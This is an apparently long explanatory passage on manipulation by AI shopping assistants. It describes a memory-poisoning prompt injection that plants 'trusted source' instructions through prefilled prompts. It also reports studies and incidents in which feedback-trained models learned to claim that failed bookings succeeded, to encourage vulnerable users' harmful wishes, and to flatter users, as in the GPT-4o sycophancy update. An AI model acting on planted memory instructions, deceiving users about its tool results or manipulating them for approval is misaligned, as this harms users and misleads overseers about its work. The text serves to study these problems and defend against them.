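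Prompt injection can target the record of the user's preferences itself. In a report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, Microsoft (2026) describes companies that added "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including some in health and finance. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal groups.

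This is evidence of attempts, but the report doesn't give the number of users' assistants that stored the instruction or bought anything because of it. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its assistant, Copilot.

When such an attempt works, the assistant treats the planted entry as the user's own preference in later conversations. This is worse than a label on a page, which adds a little to one product's value in the earlier calculation. The planted preference changes p itself, so it can outweigh real differences between products and affect purchases in other shops.

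The planted instruction can also pass the check from the section on presuppositions, that every stored preference should point to something the user said or did. It arrived in the user's message box, so it is recorded as her words, although she only clicked a button. The assistant therefore has to record how each message came about, and store preferences from text supplied by a link or web page only if the user confirms them. Microsoft advises users to review what their assistant remembers and delete entries they don't recognise. This helps, but most people have little reason to open that settings page.

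The agent's own purchases can mislead it about what the shopper wants, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. If it buys the flashy peanuts because of a label and adds them to her history, its next estimate of her taste will include a choice she never made. The agent should mark its own purchases in the history and not count them as evidence of her taste unless she approved the product after seeing the alternatives.

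### Reducing the influence of the page

An agent can gather the facts that matter to the user before it compares products. It would copy prices, sizes, ingredients and return conditions into a plain table, leave out praise, shuffle the order and ignore preselected boxes. It would then choose from the table and go back to the page only to buy. Deciding what to leave out is difficult. "Final sale" sounds like sales talk but means the buyer can't return the product, and an endorsement from a review site can be both promotion and useful advice. The agent can check an endorsement on the reviewer's own site, though this takes an extra search.

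When two products tie, the designer needs a rule the seller can't influence, such as taking the cheaper one. If the choice matters, the agent can ask the user instead.

Halimeh and colleagues propose checking each important purchase against the user's stated criteria before completing it. They also suggest that shops mark defaults and popularity labels in a form that software can recognise, so that agents can discount them. The check can fail if the stated criteria are incomplete or wrong, and the marking depends on the cooperation of sellers who profit from the nudges. Their study tested neither measure.

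### The page-variation test

An evaluator can measure a page's influence by keeping the user's profile and the two products fixed, changing one feature of the page, and recording how the choices change. The test needs a version without the feature, a version with it on one product, and a version with it on the other. Each version should be shown with the products in both orders so that position doesn't distort the result.

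Suppose an agent has the profile "wants the most peanuts for her money" and chooses between a plain and a flashy pack of the same size. The plain pack costs £2.00. The flashy one costs £2.02 in a close comparison and £2.60 in a clear one. The evaluator runs each version of the page 100 times, with and without a "best seller" label, and gets these invented results:

| Page | Buys the plain pack, close comparison | Buys the plain pack, clear comparison |
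|---|---|---|
| No label | 55 | 96 |
| Label on the plain pack | 90 | 98 |
| Label on the flashy pack | 20 | 80 |

Moving the label from one pack to the other changes the choice in 90 − 20 = 70 percent of runs in the close comparison and 98 − 80 = 18 percent in the clear one. With 100 runs per version, the margins of error are about 10 and 8 points.

Labelling the flashy pack adds fewer wrong purchases in the clear comparison than in the close one, but costs the user more. In the close comparison, the label leads to 35 more wrong purchases per 100 than no label, at 2p each, for a total of 70p. In the clear comparison, it leads to 16 more, at 60p each, for a total of £9.60. An evaluator should therefore report both how many choices changed and how much the changes cost the user, and include pairs in which the profile clearly favours one product.

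The evaluator should compare totals instead of pairing individual runs, because an agent can choose differently on the same page. On the unlabelled page in the close comparison, any two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50. If the evaluator counted changes between paired runs, even a label with no effect would appear to change about half the choices.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a cue's influence in money by varying the price of the product that carries it until the agent switches products. In the example, the flashy pack carries the label, and the agent buys the plain pack 20 percent of the time when the flashy one costs £2.02 and 80 percent of the time when it costs £2.60. If that share rises steadily between the two prices, the agent would choose each pack equally often at about £2.31. Without the label, the split was close to even at £2.02, so the label is worth roughly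 30p per pack to the seller. The amount could differ for the same agent with another prompt or pair of products.

An agent's response to one label is weak evidence of how it will respond to others. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites research in which shopping agents responded differently to "sponsored" labels and to endorsements from the shopping platform. In the paper's own experiment, the Wirecutter text had a much larger effect than most of the others. The evaluator should also replace the label with a neutral sentence in some runs, to check whether the agent is responding to praise or just to extra text.

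The same method can test how memory affects the model's choices. The evaluator runs identical purchases with and without a stored entry that calls one seller trusted, then measures how often the choice changes and how much the change costs the user. The evaluator needs to repeat all of these tests when the model or its reasoning setting changes, and periodically even when neither appears to have changed, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

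## Telling advice from manipulation

Advice and manipulation both change what people do, so a designer needs a test that separates acceptable from unacceptable influence. Forbidding an assistant to influence its user at all would also forbid it to give advice.

Two versions of one purchase show how the proposed tests differ. A shopper plans to buy the plain peanuts for £2.00. In the warning case, the assistant correctly tells her that the maker has recalled the plain pack because of mould, and she buys the flashy pack for £2.60 instead. In the flattery case, there is no recall. The assistant tells her that the flashy pack suits people with taste as good as hers, although it knows nothing about her taste, and she buys it. The purchase record is the same in both cases. Most people would say that the warning is advice and the compliment is manipulation, though a trivial kind.

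### Trying the tests on a warning and a compliment

Many accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle, who describes three common accounts: manipulation bypasses reason, tricks the person, or puts pressure on her.

The bypassing account sorts the two cases correctly. A recall notice gives the shopper a reason she can weigh, while a compliment about her taste has no bearing on the peanuts. The account handles other cases less well. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, yet Carroll and colleagues doubt that they are clearly manipulative. A speaker can also manipulate someone through her reasoning. In another of their examples, a speaker who wants to keep a traveller off a plane tells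 her about real, recent plane crashes, so she may reason soundly but from a slanted selection of facts.

On the trickery account, the compliment is manipulative only if the shopper believes it. Sher and McKenzie argued that listeners can reasonably take a speaker's choice of words as a hint. The shopper may therefore falsely conclude that the assistant has compared the packs and found the flashy one better for her. But if she knows that the compliment is empty and buys the pack because she enjoyed hearing it, the assistant hasn't tricked her.

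*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Susser and colleagues, whose definition Carroll and colleagues cite, treat covertness as the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, since people can't consent to influence they don't notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, claims only that manipulation often works covertly.

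The weaker claim fits flattery better, because flattery can work on people who recognise it. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Neither description fits a shopper who rolls her eyes at the compliment and buys the pack anyway. It is also unclear how much a person has to know. Few users understand how a developer trained their assistant or why it mentions one fact and not another, so on a strict reading even the recall notice is covert. Asking users doesn't settle this either, because they may misjudge how the system works, and being asked can prompt them to say the system influenced them.

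A designer could look at the assistant instead of the user and ask whether it has an *incentive* to change her. Carroll and colleagues use causal influence diagrams for this, which map how a system's actions lead to its reward. An incentive exists if a path runs from the action to the reward through the person's state. For an assistant rewarded for sales, the compliment improves her opinion of the flashy pack, which leads to a sale. But for one rewarded for good ratings, the warning corrects her belief about the plain pack, which leads to a grateful rating. Both diagrams contain such a path, so the incentive alone doesn't separate the cases. (How to remove harmful incentives is the subject of the next section.)

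Judging by *intention* can even make the warning look manipulative and the flattery innocent. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An assistant that issues the warning may meet all four conditions, since it could have kept quiet and expects the shopper to switch packs. An assistant that copied the compliment from advertising in its training data, without any plan, may not meet them. The philosopher Marcia Baron's account is more helpful. She requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. The assistant in the flattery case would have praised the shopper's taste whatever it was, while a careful assistant would have dropped the warning if the recall had turned out to be false.

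Harm makes a poor definition of manipulation, even though it is what a designer ultimately wants to prevent. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal that an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. If the shopper's own plain pack would have been free of mould, the warning cost her 60p for nothing and counts as harm, although it was good advice when the assistant gave it. If the compliment happens to lead her to peanuts she likes better, it counts as harmless.

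The proposal must also specify what would have happened otherwise. If we compare the person with her earlier self, every change looks suspect, including what she learns from the news. Some researchers estimate how people would have changed without the system, but for a recommender "without the system" could mean random suggestions, a competitor's suggestions or no platform at all. Choosing among these requires a judgment about which changes are good.

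The remaining test is whether the person would endorse the influence on reflection. She would presumably want to hear about the recall, but she would probably object if she learned that the assistant praises every customer's taste. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. But approval afterwards is weak evidence. Successful brainwashing leaves its victim happy about it, as Steven Byrnes (2026) notes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, so the person should judge the influence beforehand.

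Reflective endorsement handles both cases best, but it requires knowing what the user would want after thinking carefully, which is harder to infer than what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues don't choose a single definition. They recommend precautions and outside audits while the definition remains unsettled.

### Why a precise definition may not exist

Byrnes works on the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn somewhat like brains. He suspects that no one could build a safe and very powerful AI on any definition of manipulation, because the everyday idea of manipulation relies on a false picture of free will.

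An onlooker who sees a woman reach for a coffee can't predict each movement but can predict that she will drink it. People explain this by saying that she *wants* coffee, and they intuitively treat the want as a starting point with no cause behind it. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, they trace the press back to what Bob wanted and say that he manipulated her. By the same reasoning, the recall notice is advice because the switch still traces back to the shopper's own wish for edible peanuts, while the compliment is manipulation because the switch traces back to what the assistant or the shop wanted. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

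People's wants have causes, such as hormones, surroundings and past experience. The better an observer can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether an action began with her. Byrnes expects a powerful AI to see people as systems like any other, which respond predictably to what happens to them, and to see no special line between informing them and manipulating them.

He adds that people who become good at influencing others usually make full use of the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. An AI that aimed both to avoid manipulation and to bring about some other outcome could do the same. It could gradually shift people's norms towards that outcome while classifying each step as helpful advice.

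Byrnes doubts that an AI could manage with false intuitions about free will, because its idea of manipulation depends on them and it might stop using them once it modelled people accurately. He compares them to the illusion that the moon follows him when he walks at night. That illusion wouldn't stop him from planning lunar trajectories at NASA, but he would plan them without using it.

He calls this his current guess and declines to say whether it applies to language models. His argument mainly concerns definitions that must hold up against a very capable system pursuing its own goals. A shopping assistant can be useful with only a rough distinction between advice and manipulation, which is what people rely on too. The gradual drift he describes is a more immediate problem, because it could happen even if no single message looks manipulative.

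### Proposed substitutes for a definition

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, suggested a stopgap in 2024 that avoids having to tell advice from manipulation. It penalises the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want.

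In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Harms replied that the rule should protect only a person's *terminal* goals, the things she wants for their own sake, and not her plans for reaching them. Under that rule, an AI could tell her that a shop is closed, but it couldn't change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still has no idea how to train this distinction into the systems he studies.

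The narrower rule permits the recall notice, because the shopper wanted edible peanuts all along. It may also permit the compliment, if all that changes is her belief about which pack suits her. But it would block true and moving accounts of farming that many people would be glad to have heard. And if she had no settled preference before the conversation, there is no baseline for the comparison.

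Another baseline is what she would conclude with unlimited time to think under good conditions. Helping her towards that conclusion would be advice, and pushing her away from it would be manipulation. Byrnes thinks this baseline is worth considering, but he questions whether such reflection leads to a definite conclusion and doesn't know what training would make an AI aim for it.

One commenter outlined a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center, but stressed that they had low confidence in the details. The AI considers the future selves a person could become after each action it could take. It lets those selves find out what happens in the other futures, and takes an action only if they approve of it overall. The AI would not show the person an irresistible advert for paperclips, because most of their future selves would never have seen the advert and would hate the world it leads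 to.

The verdict can depend on how the designer weights these futures. Suppose one intense experience would shift someone's concern for cats over dogs by 1 point, and nothing would shift it back. If the designer gives equal weight to futures with and without the experience, the result is a shift of half a point, which comes from the weighting rather than from anything the person thinks.

Byrnes has more sympathy for an AI that provides relevant information but is indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. This matches the intuition that the recall notice is fine as long as the assistant isn't trying to sell the flashy pack. But he objects that explaining something difficult means aiming for a result. The AI has to notice where the person is confused and look for clearer explanations, so it must care what she ends up believing, and her beliefs affect what she wants.

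Two commenters offered ways to keep part of the idea. One suggested that the AI should try to help people fully understand the evidence, but not try to steer what they conclude from it. The other would let the AI influence people's beliefs on questions they have asked about, as long as it doesn't consider what they will do next. If the AI had a further concern, it would usually have to state it openly instead of framing its answer to get the result it prefers.

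This seems the most practical of the substitutes for an ordinary assistant. The assistant would make sure the shopper understood the recall and then leave the decision to her. But it would still choose which evidence to explain, so someone could follow the rule and still manipulate people by reciting true stories about plane crashes.

Minimising impact is the least promising option. It assumes that changing a person's goals has unusually large effects, so an AI that avoids large effects will leave those goals alone. But good advice can have large effects too, as Byrnes points out. Telling a user that her chest pain may be a heart attack affects her life far more than flattering her into buying different peanuts, so a rule against impact would penalise the warning more.

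### Replies to Byrnes

John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, replied that a sound definition probably exists, though he can't supply it. He thinks general intelligence works by splitting a problem into smaller ones and giving each to a part of the mind. A part could often achieve its subgoal more efficiently by taking over other parts, but a mind whose parts kept doing this couldn't carry out a complicated plan. So something must stop the parts from manipulating one another, and different kinds of mind may have arrived at the same solution.

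Byrnes answered with the example of a woman who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. She doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer and then stop caring how she looks. He thinks this is because her wish to look nice stays in the background while she works on the sweater, rather than because separate parts of her mind respect one another. Wentworth replied that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed but said they usually notice later and learn from it.

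Wentworth's argument gives a reason to keep looking for a definition, but it may not apply to an assistant and its user. The parts of one mind share an overall goal, and that goal determines which takeovers are harmful. An assistant shares its user's goals only to the extent that it has already worked out what they are.

Another commenter proposed calling a change of mind *legitimate* if the person would trust, in advance, the opinion it leads to. People normally expect their later opinions to be better informed, but not when they expect to be drunk or gaslit. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it. By this test, the shopper would trust the opinion she forms after reading the recall notice, but not the one she forms after hearing a compliment. Byrnes finds "legitimate" more helpful than "not manipulating", but he doesn't think it provides the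 precise definition he wants. The commenter agrees that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

Others thought that people could draw the line themselves. A user could tell an AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report any borderline tactics. One commenter imagined an AI that is fond of pink ponies admitting that it presents futures with ponies in a favourable light, a tactic she could then veto. A critic replied that such an AI would have a reason to steer her away from asking about its tactics, or to arrange for someone else to ask. The defender answered that an AI that truly wants to follow instructions wouldn't do this. That may be right, but it assumes that developers have already given the AI this motive.

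Another suggestion, which is easier to test, is that an AI set on a conclusion will adapt its arguments to each listener but always reach that conclusion, while honest advice leads to different conclusions for different listeners. By this test, the compliment is manipulative if the assistant sells the flashy pack to everyone, whatever their tastes. But used alone, the test would also wrongly count the recall notice as manipulation, since almost nobody wants mouldy peanuts and nearly every shopper would make the same switch.

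### Standards fitted to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two others, argues that matching a user's preferences is the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and with context, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow job would follow the criteria for that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake would help negotiate these standards.

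On this view, a good assistant tells a customer about a recall whether or not she asked, and doesn't invent compliments to sell her the more expensive pack. We can reach both judgments without estimating what she would have wanted if nobody had spoken to her. The view also explains why the same words can be acceptable in one role and not in another. People expect a salesperson to praise the goods, but they don't expect that from a doctor who earns a commission on a drug.

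The standard that a good assistant doesn't manipulate people solves only part of Byrnes's problem. The assistant still has to recognise manipulation, so the designer still has to choose among the earlier tests. Developers can instead write concrete duties, such as telling users about product recalls and never inventing a deadline. Evaluators can check whether the assistant follows these duties, but an assistant rewarded for sales may find a manipulative tactic that isn't on the list.

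Standards can also drift in the way Byrnes fears. An assistant that talks to millions of people can change what they expect of an assistant. If its developer then revises the standard to match public opinion, the assistant will have influenced the standard it is held to. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the standard fixed between reviews and having people review it without the assistant's advice, but the standard will then be slower to reflect good reasons for change.

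### What the rules now prohibit

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines several of the tests. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

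*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law's adoption, argued that a definition of manipulation should consider intent, to separate systematic cases from accidents. The final Act covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and under its recitals the provider need not intend the harm. The recitals also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a technique need not be covert. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Courts must still decide when an emotional appeal stops respecting autonomy.

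The companies' rules set no such threshold for harm. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The document also tells the assistant not to steer users to pursue its own agenda, which is a test of intention, and a separate rule prohibits flattery. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it compared its models to a high-integrity human assistant, which is a role-based standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but the 2025 version acknowledges that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow it.

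Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats avoiding manipulation as part of honesty, as Zvi Mowshowitz shows in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* adapts the text for human readers and includes a rule against psychologically manipulating users against their own interests, such as by using false urgency or threats. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against its users.

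| Rule | Main tests | Recall notice | Empty compliment | A case left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Impaired decision, changed choice, significant harm | Allowed | Probably allowed, since losing 60p isn't significant harm | A slow change of taste that leaves the user content |
| OpenAI | Agenda of the assistant's own, autonomy, role | Allowed | Prohibited as flattery | Subtle steering for a shop's agenda |
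| Anthropic | Bypassed reasoning, disclosure, the user's interests | Allowed | Prohibited if it exploits a weakness | An emotional appeal that benefits the user |

The last case could be an assistant that frightens a user into seeing a doctor. Anthropic's rules allow this if the fear is accurate and relevant to her situation, but the model has to judge that for itself. Byrnes's point about labels matters most here, because a model that approves of the outcome may be too ready to call its own influence advice. Anthropic also says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a business can't assume the same rules apply to every model it might use.

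### Checking true advice for a slant

Even without a settled definition of manipulation, an evaluator can test for some of it by changing the facts, the user's wishes and the seller's interests one at a time and checking how the advice changes. Good advice should change with the facts and the user's wishes, but not with the seller's interests, such as a commission.

Suppose the shop earns a higher commission on the flashy pack. The evaluator runs 100 conversations in which the maker has recalled the plain pack and 100 in which it has recalled the flashy one. In this invented example, the assistant mentions the recall in 96 of the plain-pack conversations and 61 of the flashy-pack ones. Every warning is true, and no single conversation looks manipulative. But the gap of 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, shows that the assistant selects facts in the shop's favour. Repeating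 the test with equal commissions would show whether the difference in commission is the cause.

To test compliments, the evaluator can vary the users' tastes. If the assistant praises the taste of a user who dislikes flashy packaging and still recommends the flashy pack, the praise has nothing to do with her actual taste. Both tests need many conversations for each kind of advice, and they can detect a slant only towards interests the evaluator thought to vary.

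## Removing the reward for changing the user

An assistant can learn to change its user even if nobody, including its developer, wants it to. Training makes behavior that received a high reward more common. If the reward is the user's rating, the assistant can raise it by giving her more of what she wants or by changing her so that she is easier to please. An *influence incentive* is a feature of an objective that rewards the assistant for changing the user's preferences or ratings.

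### How the incentive arises

Suppose the peanut shopper wants value for money and rates each week's shopping from 0 to 1. The assistant can serve her current preference by buying plain peanuts, which she rates 0.6 because the shop often runs out of her favourite size. Or it can spend the first week buying some of each kind and praising the flashy pack. This annoys her, and she rates that week 0.3. But by the second week she has come to love flashy packs, which are always in stock, and she rates every week from then on 1.0.

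| Total after | Serving her as she is | Shifting her tastes, by her ratings at the time | Shifting her tastes, by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 weeks | 6.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 |

Over one week, serving her scores higher than shifting her tastes, 0.6 to 0.3. Over two weeks, shifting her tastes scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. The last column scores the same purchases by the preferences she started with, under which a week of nothing but flashy peanuts is worth 0.1. Under those preferences, serving her scores higher over two weeks, 1.2 to 0.4.

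The assistant can shift her tastes without planning to. Its replies vary slightly between conversations, and some happen to praise flashy packs. Those replies lead to higher total ratings afterward, so training makes such praise more common. The calculation includes her ratings but not the tastes behind them, so a 1.0 from a shopper whose tastes the assistant has changed counts the same as a 1.0 from one it has served well.

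Over n weeks, the advantage of shifting her tastes is

0.3 + (n − 1) − 0.6n = 0.4n − 0.7

This is negative for one week, positive from two weeks on, and grows by 0.4 with every further week.

### A model in which preferences can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. They replace the fixed reward function with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind, θ, that the person could be in. θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same event can be worth different amounts to her at different times.

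In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he loses 100 points from the first one. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gains 100 points from each one after that. If leaving the original Bob alone is worth 0 points, showing him conspiracy theories gives the same total after two steps and a higher total from the third step on.

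The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to believe them. The converted Bob would want it always to show him more, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both standards, a problem Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. The numbers alone don't settle which Bob should decide, because another story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the shopper's doctor had told her to eat unsalted peanuts, she might rate them badly for a week, then come to like them and be glad the assistant had persisted.

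### Eight objectives

An objective therefore has to specify whose preferences score each period. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Preferences that score each period | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones the person has at the time | Influence pays once later gains exceed its initial cost |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with | Influence can pay even over one period, because her earlier self has no say |
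| Initial reward | The ones she started with | It entrenches them, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the assistant | It gives no credit for helping her improve on them, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has at the time, but the assistant must leave them to develop as they would have without it | It often permits only inaction |
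| Myopic reward | The ones she has at the time, for one period only | It can reward quick influence, and rules out useful plans |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is, and the assistant can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | It often permits only inaction |

Some existing training methods roughly match these objectives. A recommender system that learns from clicks approximates real-time reward, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. RLHF is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Suppose the peanut shopper, once her tastes have shifted, would rate even the first week at 1.0 in hindsight. Then, over a single week, the final reward is 1.0 for shifting her tastes and 0.6 for leaving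 them alone.

Initial reward can still be unsafe, even though a later change of taste can't raise the score. If an advertising campaign sold the shopper on flashy packs just before she began using the assistant, the assistant would keep her attached to them and steer her back if she lost interest. It could also change her to satisfy her original wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he wouldn't enjoy the life. An assistant that scores by this ambition motivates him to become one and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it, which is worth −10 points per period by his new preferences.

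Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to allow good influence without defining it. It rejects any policy that would score lower than doing nothing under even one set of preferences the person could come to have. From the rest, it picks a policy that no other can improve on under one set of preferences without scoring lower under another. A shopping assistant could still look for lower prices, since the shopper would welcome them whatever her taste in packaging. But it couldn't promote flashy packaging if she would have objected under her original preferences. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is leaving him alone.

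Carroll and colleagues demonstrate these failures with small invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would with real people. In these examples, the designer already knows every reward function and how the person's state of mind changes, so better data about the user wouldn't remove the problem.

The learning guarantees for assistance games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved in July 2026 also don't remove the reward for changing the user, because they assume that the sequence of the user's preferences is fixed in advance. Under that assumption, a week spent promoting flashy packs would lower that week's rating by 0.3 and bring no later gain, since the assistant can't affect the user's tastes. In the long run, their method earns on average at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn on the same sequence.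 This shows that an assistant can learn to serve changing preferences, but not that it would avoid changing them if doing so increased its reward.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user ratings produces manipulation. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old Meta model that behaved well in nearly all of the test conversations before this training. The same Llama model also played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, except in one kind of conversation, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

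They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Conversation | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user discusses a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| The user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
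| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| The user asks about politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar training also made larger models, up to Google's Gemma 2 27B, behave worse.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore repeated that experiment with only a minority of users rewarding it, and gave that minority backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when the minority was just 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when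 the backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

Some invented ratings show why such a small group is enough. Suppose most users rate good advice 0.80, but the vulnerable 2 percent rate it 0.40 and would rate encouragement 1.00. Giving everyone good advice produces an average rating of 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.792. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average to 0.804. If the model can tell the groups apart, training favours the second approach, because other users' ratings don't fall. But a developer watching the average would see it rise by only 0.012.

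Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. The filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the model learned openly harmful behaviour from the borderline cases the filter had let through.

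Standard tests often missed the problem. The researchers ran published tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the behaviour. The model's reasoning text was also a poor warning, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

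The study shows that ratings can teach a model to exploit vulnerable users, but it doesn't measure how often real ratings do so. Its conversations lasted one or two turns, so it mostly shows models learning to win approval rather than to change users' lasting preferences as in the peanut example. The researchers also tried training over up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour.

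### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

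Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

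Users' approval had served both as a reward in training and as a reason to launch. An update that makes a model better at winning approval will look like an improvement on a test that measures approval.

The case is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI does not claim in either account that the update changed what users wanted. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over such problems even when user tests look good.

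### What researchers have measured since

Users still reward some conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI for signs that they could disempower the user, for example by distorting her beliefs or values. The conversations it flagged as having moderate or severe potential to do this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This doesn't show that the flagged answers caused the higher ratings, since people who seek reassurance may also rate more generously. But a developer who trained on these ratings would reward such conversations either way.

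*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 30 decision tasks and found that, on average, they agreed with users and flattered them more than a neutral adviser would. The same measures showed no substantial trend towards more sycophancy across models released at different times. Another language model produced the ratings, so the result depends on that model's standard of neutrality.

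In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for a correction or a caveat. They wrote 3,298 messages to draw out such agreement, each in the voice of an invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

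These are stress tests with synthetic people, so they don't measure how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary use. They do show that a profile that helps an assistant infer what a user wants can also make it less likely to tell her that she is wrong. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, so a designer could withhold the profile when a user asks about a fact and supply it when she asks for a recommendation.

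### Shortening the horizon

The simplest change to the training objective is to reward each answer only for its immediate result. In the peanut example, this removes the reward for shifting the shopper's tastes, because shifting them earns 0.3 to 0.6 less in the first week. Carroll and colleagues add that if a kind of influence takes several steps, a model trained over fewer steps can't learn it.

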